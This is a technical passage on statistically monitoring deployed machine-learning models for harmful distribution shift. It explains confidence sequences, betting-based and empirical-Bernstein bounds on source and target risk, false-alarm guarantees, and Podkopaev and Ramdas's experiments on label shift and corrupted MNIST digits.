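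$$\bar Z_t - z_\delta \frac{\hat\sigma_t}{\sqrt{t}},$$

where $\bar Z_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the first $t$ observations, and $z_\delta$ is 1.28 for $\delta = 0.1$. They put a confidence sequence based on betting, the kind of bound that their monitor uses, through the same test, and its error rate stayed below 10%.

Ordinary tests cause the same trouble in software for monitoring deployed models. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes a trial that ran common drift detectors daily on data that did not drift. Several raised alarms on multiple days. With fewer than 200 samples, the population stability index raised alarms on nearly all of the 30 days.

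### The cost of correcting for each look

Statisticians call the division of $\delta$ among the looks a Bonferroni correction. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two versions for an unlimited number of looks. Under the power correction, look $i$ gets $\delta/2^i$. Under the polynomial correction, the inverse-square scheme mentioned earlier, the look gets $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, which decreases more slowly.

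The next table shows how much these corrections loosen the lower bound. Its values come from the formula for the ordinary bound, applied to their setting with a sample mean of exactly 0.6. The last column gives the number of observations needed before the lower bound reaches 0.55.

| Bound | Distance below the mean at $t = 100$ | Distance below the mean at $t = 1{,}000$ | Observations needed to reach 0.55 |
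|---|---|---|---|
| One look, at a sample size fixed in advance | 0.063 | 0.020 | About 160 |
| Polynomial correction, a look every 25 observations | 0.131 | 0.061 | About 1,700 |
| Power correction, a look every 25 observations | 0.122 | 0.114 | Never |
| Polynomial correction, a look at every observation | 0.214 | 0.082 | About 3,100 |

Under the power correction, the permitted error shrinks so fast that it cancels the benefit of more data. The bound stays about 0.11 below the mean forever, so a monitor using it would never detect an increase in risk smaller than that. Under the polynomial correction, the bound approaches the mean, but looking more often makes it looser. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the betting-based confidence sequence was tighter than the corrected bounds at every sample size, and it allowed a look after every observation.

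The corrected bounds also rely on a normal approximation that is unreliable far into the tail. At the fortieth look, the power correction allows an error probability of about one in ten trillion, and the bound's actual error probability may be higher.

A less conservative correction accounts for the data that the looks share. For 10 looks and an overall error of 5%, Bonferroni would test each look at 0.5%, whereas Pocock calculated that each can be tested at 1.06%. But this calculation requires knowing the number of looks in advance, and that number is unknown for a monitor that runs as long as the model is in use.

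### What δ says about an alarm

Setting $\delta = 0.05$ limits the chance of an alarm to at most 5% for a model without a harmful shift. The chance that a given alarm is false can be higher or lower than 5%, because it also depends on how common harmful shifts are.

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 models with $\delta = 0.05$. Ten of them suffer a harmful shift, and the monitors detect 90% of these, giving 9 true alarms. The other 990 models can produce up to about 50 false alarms, so as many as 85% of all alarms could be false. If 500 models had suffered harmful shifts, there would be 450 true alarms and at most about 25 false ones, so at most about 5% of alarms would be false. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, gives a similar example from drug research. If 10% of 1,000 candidate drugs work and each test has a power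 of 80%, testing at the 5% level gives 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positives are false.

The figure of 50 false alarms is a worst case over the entire life of the monitors. Reaching it would require 990 models whose risk had risen almost to the limit of the tolerance, and most healthy models are far below that limit.

A company that expects few harmful shifts can choose a smaller $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, the 990 models would produce about one false alarm at most. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for confidence bounds, the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$, so going from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies it by about 2.3. The extra labeling seems worthwhile if each false alarm means taking a model out of service.

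The guarantee also applies to each monitor separately. Timans and colleagues test many candidate settings of a predictor and note that their false-alarm control holds over time for each setting but not across settings. A hospital that monitors 20 patient groups with $\delta = 0.05$ for each should expect up to one false alarm on average. To limit the probability of any false alarm to 5%, it could use $\delta = 0.0025$ for each group.

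### What silence means

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is safe. Early on, there may be too few labels to trigger an alarm. Suppose the share of class 1 in the two-class example has been 0.75 since deployment and the predictor has made 13 errors in its first 50 cases. The observed error rate is 0.26, twice the source risk, but even an ordinary 95% lower bound would be only about 0.16, well below the threshold of 0.202. The lower bound from a confidence sequence would be lower still.

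Some harmful shifts are also too small for the monitor to detect, no matter how many labels it receives. In the example, a shift is harmful if the risk exceeds 0.177, but the monitor raises an alarm only when $L_t$ exceeds 0.202. If the target risk settles at 0.19 and the target bounds are correct, $L_t$ never exceeds 0.19, so there is never an alarm. The undetectable range is as wide as the gap between $U_S$ and $R_S$. The hospital can narrow it with a larger hold-out sample, but not with more labels after deployment.

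To get positive evidence of safety, a hospital would have to test the opposite null hypothesis, that the risk is too high. It could check whether an upper bound on the target risk lies below a lower bound on the source risk plus $\varepsilon$. Timans and colleagues describe a similar reversed test with a fixed ceiling, for data that all come from one distribution. If the distribution may change, a favourable result applies only to the data seen so far.

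### An unlucky hold-out sample

Random errors in the target data tend to average out as labels accumulate, but an error in $U_S$ remains for as long as the monitor uses it. Suppose the target risk in the two-class example stays at exactly 0.177, the highest value under the null hypothesis, and the hold-out sample contains 95 errors in 1,000 cases, when the expected number was 127. The chance of so few errors is about one in a thousand. $U_S$ would then be about 0.12, which is below $R_S$, and the alarm threshold would be about 0.17. As labels accumulate, $L_t$ approaches 0.177 and is practically certain to cross the threshold and cause a false alarm, although this might take tens of thousands of labels.

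This is consistent with the guarantee because $\delta$ bounds the false-alarm probability averaged over possible hold-out samples. With $\delta_S = \delta_T = 0.025$, up to 2.5% of samples give a $U_S$ that is too low, and for these the false-alarm probability can be close to 1. For the rest, it is at most 2.5%. In the example, the unlucky sample can cause a false alarm only if the running risk goes above 0.17, so a model whose risk has barely risen is safe from this kind of false alarm. A larger hold-out sample reduces the typical error in $U_S$, which narrows the range of risks at which that error can cause a false alarm.

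Engineers who monitor factories with control charts, which signal when measurements move away from a reference level, have studied the same problem. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, distinguish a chart's performance with one reference sample from its average performance over many. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated a chart that would raise a false alarm every 100 observations on average if the reference mean were known exactly. When they estimated the mean from past data, the average time to a false alarm varied a lot between estimates, even with 1,000 past observations, and could be much shorter than 100. Adjusting the threshold so that the average over all estimates was 100 hardly helped. They recommend a threshold that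 gives an average time of at least 100 with 90% probability over the reference samples. $U_S$ protects against the same error by allowing for the possibility that the hold-out sample makes the model look too good.

A monitor that makes no such allowance can raise far too many false alarms. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on classifiers that screen for harmful content, includes a test with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%. One monitor, whose threshold came from a point estimate of its reference rate, raised an alarm in 87 of 90 runs on a stream without drift. When the threshold came from replaying drift-free data instead, the monitor raised an alarm in 8 of 90 runs.

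An error in $U_S$ affects every monitor that uses the bound. Suppose a vendor computes $U_S$ once and supplies it to 1,000 hospitals. The expected number of false alarms is still at most 50, but the alarms are no longer independent. If the hold-out sample happened to make $U_S$ too low, every hospital whose risk is close to the limit could eventually get a false alarm. Restarting the monitors with the same $U_S$ would not fix this, so the vendor would have to compute a new bound from a fresh hold-out sample.

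## Computing the bounds on source and target risk

Both $U_S$ and $L_t$ consist of an estimate of the risk and a margin for sampling error, and a smaller margin leads to an earlier alarm. The source bound is easier to compute because the hold-out sample has a fixed size.

### The source bound

The simplest choice comes from Hoeffding's inequality of 1963. If $\hat R_S$ is the average of $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1, then

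$$U_S = \hat R_S + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_S)}{2n}}$$

lies above $R_S$ with probability at least $1-\delta_S$. With 1,000 hold-out cases and $\delta_S = 0.025$, the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/2000} \approx 0.043$. Four times as many cases would halve it. The error probability matters much less, and even $\delta_S = 0.04$ would only reduce the margin to 0.040. For a loss that ranges from 0 to 10, the user divides every loss by 10 first, so the margin in the original units is ten times as large.

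Hoeffding's formula uses nothing about the losses except their range. It therefore has to allow for the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4, the variance of a classifier that is wrong half the time. The classifier in the two-class example is wrong on 12.7% of source cases, so its losses have a variance of only $0.127 \times 0.873 \approx 0.111$. Variance-adaptive bounds estimate the variance from the sample and adjust the margin to it. For large samples, a good one has a margin of about

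$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta_S)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. At $\sigma = 1/2$ this equals Hoeffding's margin, and for any smaller $\sigma$ it is smaller. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derived a bound that reaches this limit without knowing $\sigma$ in advance.

In the two-class example, the limit is 0.029. Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained a margin of 0.025 with variance-adaptive bounds, although they do not state which $\delta_S$ they used. These bounds help more when the model is accurate. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, a variance-adaptive bound from 1,000 cases has a margin of about 0.011, a quarter of the margin from Hoeffding's bound.

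For the 0–1 loss, we can also use an exact method, the binomial calculation that gave an upper bound of 16% for ten errors in 100 cases. For 127 errors in 1,000 cases and $\delta_S = 0.025$, its margin is 0.022. This method only works for losses that are either 0 or 1, so a user who monitors the Brier score needs one of the variance-adaptive bounds.

### Harmful shifts that the monitor cannot detect

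The margin of the source bound also determines the width of the zone between $R_S + \varepsilon$ and $U_S + \varepsilon$. If the target risk settles in this zone, the shift is harmful, but the monitor cannot reliably detect it however many labels it receives, because the probability of an alarm is at most $\delta_T$. In the two-class example, the zone runs from 0.177 to 0.202, which corresponds to a class 1 share between 0.44 and 0.53.

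The next table shows the upper end of the zone for hold-out samples of different sizes. The lower end is always 0.177. The last column is calculated by assuming that the margin, which is 0.025 at 1,000 cases, scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is slightly optimistic for the smallest sample.

| Hold-out cases | Upper end of the zone with Hoeffding's bound | Upper end with a variance-adaptive bound |
|---|---|---|
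| 250 | 0.263 | 0.227 |
| 1,000 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| 4,000 | 0.198 | 0.190 |
| 16,000 | 0.188 | 0.183 |

With 250 cases and Hoeffding's bound, the zone includes 0.260, the risk at a class 1 share of 0.75, so the monitor would probably never react to a doubling of the error rate. Narrowing the zone to one percentage point would require about 18,400 hold-out cases with Hoeffding's bound and about 6,250 with the variance-adaptive bound.

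A user who cannot get more hold-out cases could lower the tolerance instead. With $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the alarm threshold in the example drops to 0.177, and the monitor can eventually detect any risk above that. But the false-alarm guarantee then covers only models whose risk has risen by at most 0.025, so a model whose risk has risen by 0.04 may cause an alarm. A fixed ceiling avoids this trade-off because the threshold is then a known number with no margin.

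Risks just above the zone can be detected in principle, but only with very many labels. With a threshold of 0.202 and $\delta_T = 0.025$, even with the best possible bets, in the sense explained below, detection takes about 380 labels when the target risk is 0.26, about 1,600 when it is 0.23, and about 19,000 when it is 0.21.

### Betting against a value of the risk

The tightest bounds for the target come from a betting game like the one behind conformal test martingales, except that the gambler now bets on the losses themselves. Write $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ for the losses on the target cases, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose for now that the target risk is constant. To test whether the risk could be as low as some value $m$, the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the losses will average more than $m$. After $t$ losses the capital is

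$$K_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (Z_i - m)\bigr).$$

The bet $\lambda_i$ controls how much of the capital is at stake on case $i$. The gambler must choose it before seeing $Z_i$, and it must lie between 0 and $1/m$ so that the capital never becomes negative. The sequence $K_t(m)$ is the wealth process for $m$.

For example, take $m = 0.2$, a bet of 1 each time, and the losses 1, 0, 0, 1. An error multiplies the wealth by $1 + (1 - 0.2) = 1.8$, and a correct prediction multiplies it by $1 + (0 - 0.2) = 0.8$. The wealth after each case is 1.8, 1.44, 1.15 and 2.07, so the gambler has roughly doubled the capital.

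If the risk really is 0.2, the game is fair, because the expected multiplier is $0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$. If the risk is lower than 0.2, the gambler loses on average. Either way, large wealth is unlikely, and Ville's inequality limits its probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\exists t \ge 1 : K_t(m) \ge 1/\delta\right) \le \delta \quad \text{if } R_T \le m.$$

To see why, take $\delta = 0.025$, so the limit $1/\delta$ is 40. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 40, or after $n$ cases if that comes first. No bet is favourable, so the expected wealth on stopping is at most 1. The wealth is never negative, so if the gambler reached 40 with a probability above 1/40, the expected wealth would be above 1. The probability of reaching 40 within $n$ cases is therefore at most 1/40. This is true for every $n$, so it is also true if the game never ends.

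Applying the same argument only to the wealth after the last case gives Markov's inequality, $\mathbb{P}(K_n(m) \ge 1/\delta) \le \delta$. *STaR-Bets* (2025) uses it to build confidence intervals for a single sample. Markov's inequality is enough for a hold-out sample, but the target bound needs Ville's inequality because the monitor checks the bound repeatedly.

A single game tests one value of $m$. To get a bound, the gambler plays against every value between 0 and 1 at the same time, starting each game with a capital of 1. Wealth of $1/\delta_T$ or more in the game against $m$ is strong evidence that the risk is higher than $m$, so the gambler rejects that value. The lower bound is the smallest value not yet rejected:

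$$L_t = \inf\{m \in [0,1] : K_t(m) < 1/\delta_T\}.$$

$L_t$ can lie above the true risk only if the gambler has rejected the true risk. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most $\delta_T$, so the bounds form a confidence sequence. The guarantee depends only on the game against the true value, so no correction for multiple tests is needed, even though there are infinitely many games.

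After the four losses above, even the wealth against $m = 0$ is only $2 \times 1 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$, so the gambler cannot reject any value of $m$, and $L_4 = 0$. Suppose instead that 20 cases have produced 10 errors, again with a bet of 1 each time. The wealth against $m$ is then $\bigl((2-m)(1-m)\bigr)^{10}$. This is 45.9 for $m = 0.19$ and 38.3 for $m = 0.20$, so the gambler has rejected 0.19 but not 0.20. Solving for a wealth of 40 gives $L_{20} \approx 0.198$, far below the observed error rate of 50%.

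In practice, a program tracks the wealth for a grid of values of $m$, such as 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on, and finds where it falls below $1/\delta_T$. This works because the wealth decreases as $m$ increases, provided that the bets follow a suitable rule. A monitor that only needs to raise an alarm can track a single game, the one against $m = U_S + \varepsilon$, because $L_t$ passes this threshold when the wealth in that game reaches $1/\delta_T$. This takes one multiplication per label.

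The wealth also stays non-negative when a loss is greater than 1. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) uses this to derive lower bounds for quantities with no upper limit, and notes that upper bounds for them are much harder to get. A risk monitor therefore needs the loss to have an upper limit mainly so that it can compute $U_S$. If it used a fixed threshold instead of $U_S$, it could track a loss with no upper limit.

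### How much to bet

Any rule for choosing the bets gives a valid bound, but the rule determines how fast the wealth grows when the risk is too high. Suppose the target risk is 0.26 and the gambler bets against 0.2. The table compares different constant bets in this case. The growth rate is the average change in the natural logarithm of the wealth per label, and the last column divides $\ln 40 \approx 3.69$ by it.

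| Bet | Multiplier after an error | Multiplier after a correct prediction | Growth rate | Labels needed to reach 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.0051 | About 730 |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.0084 | About 440 |
| 0.375 | 1.30 | 0.925 | 0.0105 | About 350 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.0019 | About 1,900 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.80 | −0.0123 | Typically never |

The best constant bet for the 0–1 loss is

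$$\lambda^* = \frac{R_T - m}{m(1-m)} = \frac{0.06}{0.16} = 0.375.$$

With a bet of 1, the gambler's capital shrinks by a geometric average of about 1.2% per label, and after 350 labels typically little more than 1% is left. The expected wealth still rises by 6% with each label, but only because of a small number of extremely lucky runs. In most runs, the many small losses outweigh the gains. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore aim for a high expected logarithm of the wealth.

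The best bet multiplies the wealth by $1.30 = 0.26/0.20$ after an error and by $0.925 = 0.74/0.80$ after a correct prediction. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome under a risk of 0.26 divided by its probability under a risk of 0.20, so the wealth is the likelihood ratio in Wald's test of one error rate against the other. Wald's test requires both rates in advance, but the gambler can start without knowing the target risk and adjust the bets as the losses arrive.

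Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a rule that uses the estimated variance $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ of the earlier losses. In its one-sided form, it is

$$\lambda_t(m) = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta_T)}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}\, t \ln(t+1)}},\; \frac{c}{m}\right), \qquad c = \tfrac12 \text{ or } \tfrac34.$$

The cap $c/m$ prevents the gambler from losing more than a share $c$ of the capital on one case. The first expression shrinks as labels accumulate because the values of $m$ still in doubt lie closer to the true risk, and the best bet against a value close to the truth is small. At a target risk of 0.26, the rule sets a bet of about 1.3 on the tenth label, 0.29 on the hundredth and 0.14 on the 350th. The early bets are too high for the game against 0.2 and the late ones are too low, so this gambler typically needs more than 350 labels.

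The logarithm in the denominator lets the same rule work for a stream of any length. If the number of cases $n$ is known, the rule can use $n$ in place of $t\ln(t+1)$. With $n = 350$, the bet in the example would be a constant 0.33, close to the best bet. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how to bet with a fixed deadline, which would suit a model that its owner plans to replace after a certain number of cases.

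A hold-out sample has such a deadline, and betting gives a source bound too. The gambler bets in the other direction, with multipliers $1 - \lambda_i(Z_i - m)$, and $U_S$ is the largest value of $m$ not rejected. Podkopaev and Ramdas use this bound in their experiments on real images. They also take the lowest of the upper bounds computed as the program works through the sample, which is valid because the source risk does not change.

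The result depends on the order of the hold-out cases, even though that order carries no information. The user can average the wealth over many random orders and apply Markov's inequality to the average, but can then no longer take the lowest bound reached along the way. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that averaging neither helped nor hurt.

### Two bounds with explicit formulas

The betting bound requires a search over $m$. The two predictably mixed bounds use a formula instead, but their margins are somewhat larger. "Predictably mixed" means that the user sets each $\lambda_i$ from the earlier losses, as in betting.

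The first relies on a fact that Hoeffding proved. If a loss $Z$ between 0 and 1 has mean $m$, then $\exp(\lambda(Z - m) - \lambda^2/8)$ has an expected value of at most 1. The product of such factors is therefore the wealth of a gambler in a game that is fair or slightly unfavourable, and Ville's inequality applies to it. The gambler rejects $m$ when

$$\sum_{i=1}^t \lambda_i (Z_i - m) - \sum_{i=1}^t \frac{\lambda_i^2}{8} \ge \ln(1/\delta_T).$$

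Unlike the product in the betting game, this is easy to solve for $m$. The result is the predictably mixed Hoeffding bound:

$$L_t = \frac{\sum_{i\le t} \lambda_i Z_i}{\sum_{i\le t} \lambda_i} - \frac{\ln(1/\delta_T) + \sum_{i\le t} \lambda_i^2/8}{\sum_{i\le t} \lambda_i}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/\delta_T)}{t\ln(t+1)}},\; 1\right).$$

The first fraction is a weighted average of the losses. In the second, $\ln(1/\delta_T)$ accounts for the required confidence, and its contribution shrinks as more labels arrive because the sum in the denominator grows. The terms $\lambda_i^2/8$ account for random variation, with the variance taken to be as large as possible.

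Setting every $\lambda_i$ to $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ turns the margin after $n$ cases into Hoeffding's $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. But constant weights are a poor choice for an unlimited stream. With the value that is best for 1,000 labels, the margin would never fall below 0.021. If the weights shrink too fast, the sum in the denominator hardly grows, so the margin barely improves. The recommended weights make the margin shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln t / t}$.

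The second formula, the predictably mixed empirical-Bernstein bound, replaces the worst-case variance with the observed one:

$$L_t = \frac{\sum_{i\le t} \lambda_i Z_i}{\sum_{i\le t} \lambda_i} - \frac{\ln(1/\delta_T) + \sum_{i\le t} 4(Z_i - \hat\mu_{i-1})^2\, \psi(\lambda_i)/4}{\sum_{i\le t} \lambda_i}, \qquad \psi(\lambda) = -\ln(1-\lambda) - \lambda.$$

$\hat\mu_{i-1}$ is the average of the losses before case $i$, pulled slightly towards 1/2 so that it is defined from the start. The weights follow the betting rule above, but with a cap of $c$ instead of $c/m$. For small $\lambda$, $\psi(\lambda)/4$ is close to $\lambda^2/8$, so the main difference from the Hoeffding version is the factor $4(Z_i - \hat\mu_{i-1})^2$. This factor averages about four times the variance of the losses, or 0.77 at a risk of 0.26 and 0.04 at a risk of 0.01, so the formula helps most when errors are rare.

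Putting an estimated variance into a bound designed for normally distributed data can produce intervals that are too narrow. In simulations by Howard and colleagues, where observations were 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, such intervals missed the true mean more often than permitted. An empirical-Bernstein bound kept its guarantee and was only slightly wider in large samples. A long run without errors makes the estimated variance too small, and the function $\psi$ allows for this by growing faster than a square.

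*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein bounds are special cases of betting. They correspond to games with slightly unfavourable odds, whereas the game that defines $K_t(m)$ is exactly fair when $m$ is the true risk. This is one reason the bound based on $K_t(m)$ is usually tighter.

### A bound for a drifting risk

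All the target bounds so far assume a common mean, that is, the same expected loss for every case whatever the earlier losses were. Other properties of the losses, such as their variance, may change. If the mean changes, the predictably mixed bounds apply to a weighted average of the expected losses instead of the running risk. With the empirical-Bernstein weights at a risk of 0.26, the first case counts about seven times as much as the thousandth. The betting bound has no such simple interpretation, because each game is against a single fixed value.

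To cover the running risk, Howard and colleagues start from the ordinary average of the losses. Their conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound is

$$L_t = \bar Z_t - \frac{u(V_t)}{t}, \qquad V_t = \sum_{i=1}^t (Z_i - \hat Z_i)^2,$$

where $\bar Z_t$ is the unweighted average of the first $t$ losses and $\hat Z_i$ is a prediction of $Z_i$ made before it arrives, such as the average of the earlier losses. $V_t$ measures how much the losses have varied so far. The function $u$ sets how far the sum of the losses may exceed its expected value before the excess counts as evidence.

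The guarantee rests on an inequality for a single case. Write $\mu_i$ for the expected loss on case $i$, which may differ from case to case. For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\bigl(\lambda(Z_i - \mu_i) - \psi(\lambda)(Z_i - \hat Z_i)^2\bigr)\right] \le e^{\lambda d_i}(1 - \lambda d_i) \le 1, \qquad d_i = \hat Z_i - \mu_i.$$

The first step uses the fact that $\exp(\lambda x - \psi(\lambda)x^2) \le 1 + \lambda x$ for every $x \ge -1$, with $x = Z_i - \hat Z_i$. The second holds because $1 - x \le e^{-x}$ for any $x$. The result does not depend on the value of $\mu_i$ or on the quality of the prediction $\hat Z_i$. Multiplying these factors with the same $\lambda$ for every case gives a wealth process

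$$\exp\bigl(\lambda S_t - \psi(\lambda) V_t\bigr), \qquad S_t = \sum_{i=1}^t (Z_i - \mu_i) = t\,(\bar Z_t - \bar R_t).$$

Because $\lambda$ is constant, all cases have equal weight, and the expected losses add up to $t$ times the running risk, whatever path they took. (Here the $\mu_i$ are expectations given the earlier losses, and for independent cases their average is exactly $\bar R_t$.)

A constant $\lambda$ would again leave a margin that never shrinks to zero. Howard and colleagues avoid this by dividing the initial capital among all values of $\lambda$ at once, according to a probability distribution $F$. The total is still a wealth process, and at any time most of it comes from the values of $\lambda$ that suit the amount of data so far. The function $u$ is the largest excess at which the total remains below the limit:

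$$u(v) = \sup\left\{s : \int \exp\bigl(\lambda s - \psi(\lambda) v\bigr)\, dF(\lambda) < \frac{1}{\delta_T}\right\}.$$

If $1-\lambda$ follows a gamma distribution cut off at 0 and 1, the integral has an explicit form. Write $\Gamma$ for the gamma function and $\gamma$ for the regularised lower incomplete gamma function, both of which are standard in statistical software. The integral is then

$$\frac{\rho^\rho}{\Gamma(\rho)\,\gamma(\rho,\rho)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(v+\rho)\,\gamma(v+\rho,\, s+v+\rho)}{(s+v+\rho)^{v+\rho}} \cdot e^{s+v}.$$

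A program finds the $s$ at which this equals $1/\delta_T$. The distribution is "conjugate" in the sense that it makes the integral solvable.

The user chooses $\rho$ before monitoring begins, which sets the value of $V_t$ at which the bound is tightest. If the user guesses this value too low, the bound is only slightly wider than it could have been. For a closely related bound based on the normal distribution, Howard and colleagues calculated that the margin is about 3.0 standard deviations at the intended amount of data and 3.6 at a hundred times that amount. The user can reduce $V_t$ with better predictions. For example, if a model's errors follow a weekly pattern, $\hat Z_i$ could be the average loss on the same weekday.

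In the two-class example, suppose the target risk is a constant 0.26, $\delta_T = 0.025$, and 1,000 labels have arrived. The average margins are about 0.061 for the predictably mixed Hoeffding bound, 0.053 for the predictably mixed empirical-Bernstein bound, and 0.047 for the conjugate-mixture bound with $\rho = 6.1$. An ordinary bound for a single look would have a margin of 0.027. On an average stream, the empirical-Bernstein and conjugate-mixture bounds would already be above the alarm threshold of 0.202, while the Hoeffding bound, at 0.199, would be just below it. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the conjugate-mixture bound with the betting bound on the same problem and found the betting bound tighter only for small numbers of labels, so a bound that handles drift need not be looser.

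It makes the bound slower to compute, because the program must solve an equation at every check. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report that their explicit empirical-Bernstein formula was more than 500 times faster. For one model with a few thousand labels a day, either method is fast enough. Howard and colleagues also give an explicit formula that covers a drifting average, but its margin in the example would be about 0.075.

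The newer bound by Chugg and Ramdas is explicit and covers a drifting average too. They start from the same inequality but exchange the roles of $\lambda$ and the data, so that each case contributes the factor

$$\exp\bigl(\xi (Z_i - \mu_i) - \xi^2\, \psi(|Z_i - \hat Z_i|)\bigr),$$

where $\xi$ takes the place of the bet. The bet now appears only as $\xi$ and $\xi^2$, as it would for normally distributed data, which makes it much easier to average over bets. In their experiments, the bound became tighter than the predictably mixed empirical-Bernstein bound at around 500 to 1,000 observations and was looser before that.

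If the risk is constant, the highest $L_t$ so far is also a valid lower bound, and some software reports that value. If the risk drifts, the running risk may fall below an earlier bound, so only the latest $L_t$ applies to it. Both versions first cross the threshold at the same time, so the choice does not affect when the alarm is raised.

The table summarises the options for losses between 0 and 1. The betting bound on $R_T$ also works for losses with no upper limit.

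| Bound | Quantity covered | Assumption | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, fixed sample | $R_S$ | Independent cases from the source | One explicit formula, used once |
| Exact binomial | $R_S$ for the 0–1 loss | Independent cases from the source | One equation to solve, once |
| Betting, fixed sample | $R_S$ | Common mean | One search over $m$ |
| Predictably mixed Hoeffding | Constant $R_T$, at all times | Common mean | Explicit formula, a few additions per label |
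| Predictably mixed empirical-Bernstein | Constant $R_T$, at all times | Common mean | Explicit formula, a few additions per label |
| Betting | Constant $R_T$, at all times | Common mean | One multiplication per label for each grid value, or a single one to check the alarm threshold |
| Conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein | Running risk $\bar R_t$, at all times | Independent cases, whose mean may drift | One equation to solve at each check |
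| Chugg and Ramdas | Running risk $\bar R_t$, at all times | Independent cases, whose mean may drift | Explicit formula |

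## Experiments with true labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on simulated data and on images, with the correct label available after every prediction. They wanted to know whether it raises an alarm for harmful shifts but not for benign ones, and how much earlier the alarm comes with tighter bounds.

### Label shift in the two-class problem

The main experiment uses the two-class example with a source share of 0.25 for class 1. The researchers computed $U_S$ from 1,000 source cases and set $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They tried 20 values of the target share $\pi$, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. For each value, they drew at most 40 batches of 50 target cases and checked for an alarm as the batches came in. They repeated this 250 times, so the standard error of a measured alarm rate is at most about three percentage points.

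A shift is harmful here when $\pi$ exceeds 0.44, so nine of the 20 shares are benign and eleven are harmful. Alarms came more often and sooner as the shift grew worse. At a given share, the test with betting bounds had the most power and needed the fewest labels. The predictably mixed empirical-Bernstein bounds also did better than Hoeffding's.

The next table gives an idea of how large these differences are. Its values are calculated from the formulas for the bounds for an average stream, with $\delta_S = \delta_T = 0.025$ and the same type of bound on both sides.

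| Type of bound | Alarm threshold | Labels needed at $\pi = 0.75$ | Labels needed at $\pi = 0.90$ | Smallest $\pi$ detected within 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.220 | About 3,000 | About 500 | About 0.78 |
| Empirical-Bernstein | 0.202 | About 800 | About 270 | About 0.68 |

Hoeffding's bounds delay the alarm because the source bound raises the threshold and the target bound approaches the risk more slowly. At $\pi = 0.75$, where the error rate has doubled, a typical run with these bounds would reach the experiment's limit of 2,000 labels without an alarm.

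Better bets can improve detection only to a limited extent. With a threshold of 0.202, even a gambler who knew the target risk in advance would typically need more than 2,000 labels to detect any share below about 0.63. Four of the eleven harmful shares are in that range, so the monitor misses them in most runs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas repeated the experiment with the Brier score and a relative tolerance of 10%, and the types of bound ranked in the same order. This test is much stricter. The source risk is 0.092, so an increase of 0.009 counts as harmful, and the risk rises by that much once $\pi$ exceeds about 0.30. With Hoeffding's source bound, the alarm threshold is about 0.149, so the monitor could not reliably detect a share $\pi$ below about 0.57.

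### A drifting class share

In the next simulation, $\pi$ started at 0.25 and rose by 0.1 after every 200 cases until it reached 0.85. The test used the conjugate-mixture bound, which allows for drift, and consistently detected the harmful increase.

The alarm cannot have come quickly. The error rate on new cases passes 0.177, the highest acceptable value if $\varepsilon$ is again 0.05, at case 401, when $\pi$ reaches 0.45. The running risk passes 0.177 only at about case 945, because it includes the early cases, when the error rate was lower. It reaches the typical alarm threshold of 0.202 at about case 1,320. At that point the predictor is wrong on almost 29% of new cases, and its error rate has been unacceptable for more than 900 cases. $L_t$ crosses the threshold even later, unless one of the bounds is wrong.

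### Corrupted digits

In the image experiments, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained networks on clean images and monitored them on corrupted ones. They used the betting bound for the source and the conjugate-mixture bound for the target.

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and MNIST-C contains the same digits corrupted in various ways. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on clean digits and set a tolerance of ten percentage points on the error rate. They fed the network batches of 50 images, either clean or with one of three corruptions: motion blur, a zigzag line drawn across the digit, or translation, which moves the digit in a random direction. They ran each condition 50 times.

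The monitor detected no loss of performance on clean digits. Of the three corruptions, only translation was consistently harmful. To a person it looks the mildest, because a moved digit is as legible as before, whereas a zigzag partly covers it. Translation was probably harmful because the network's last layers assign separate weights to each position in the image, and its training data included no deliberately moved digits. The paper that introduced MNIST-C had already reported that such networks tend to fail on translated digits.

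The researchers trained five networks, because a single one could have had an unusual weakness, and ran the monitor on each with 25 random orderings of the images. Translation was harmful to all five. This is good evidence for monitoring the loss instead of the inputs, because someone judging the corruptions by eye would have ranked them wrongly.

### Prediction sets in fog

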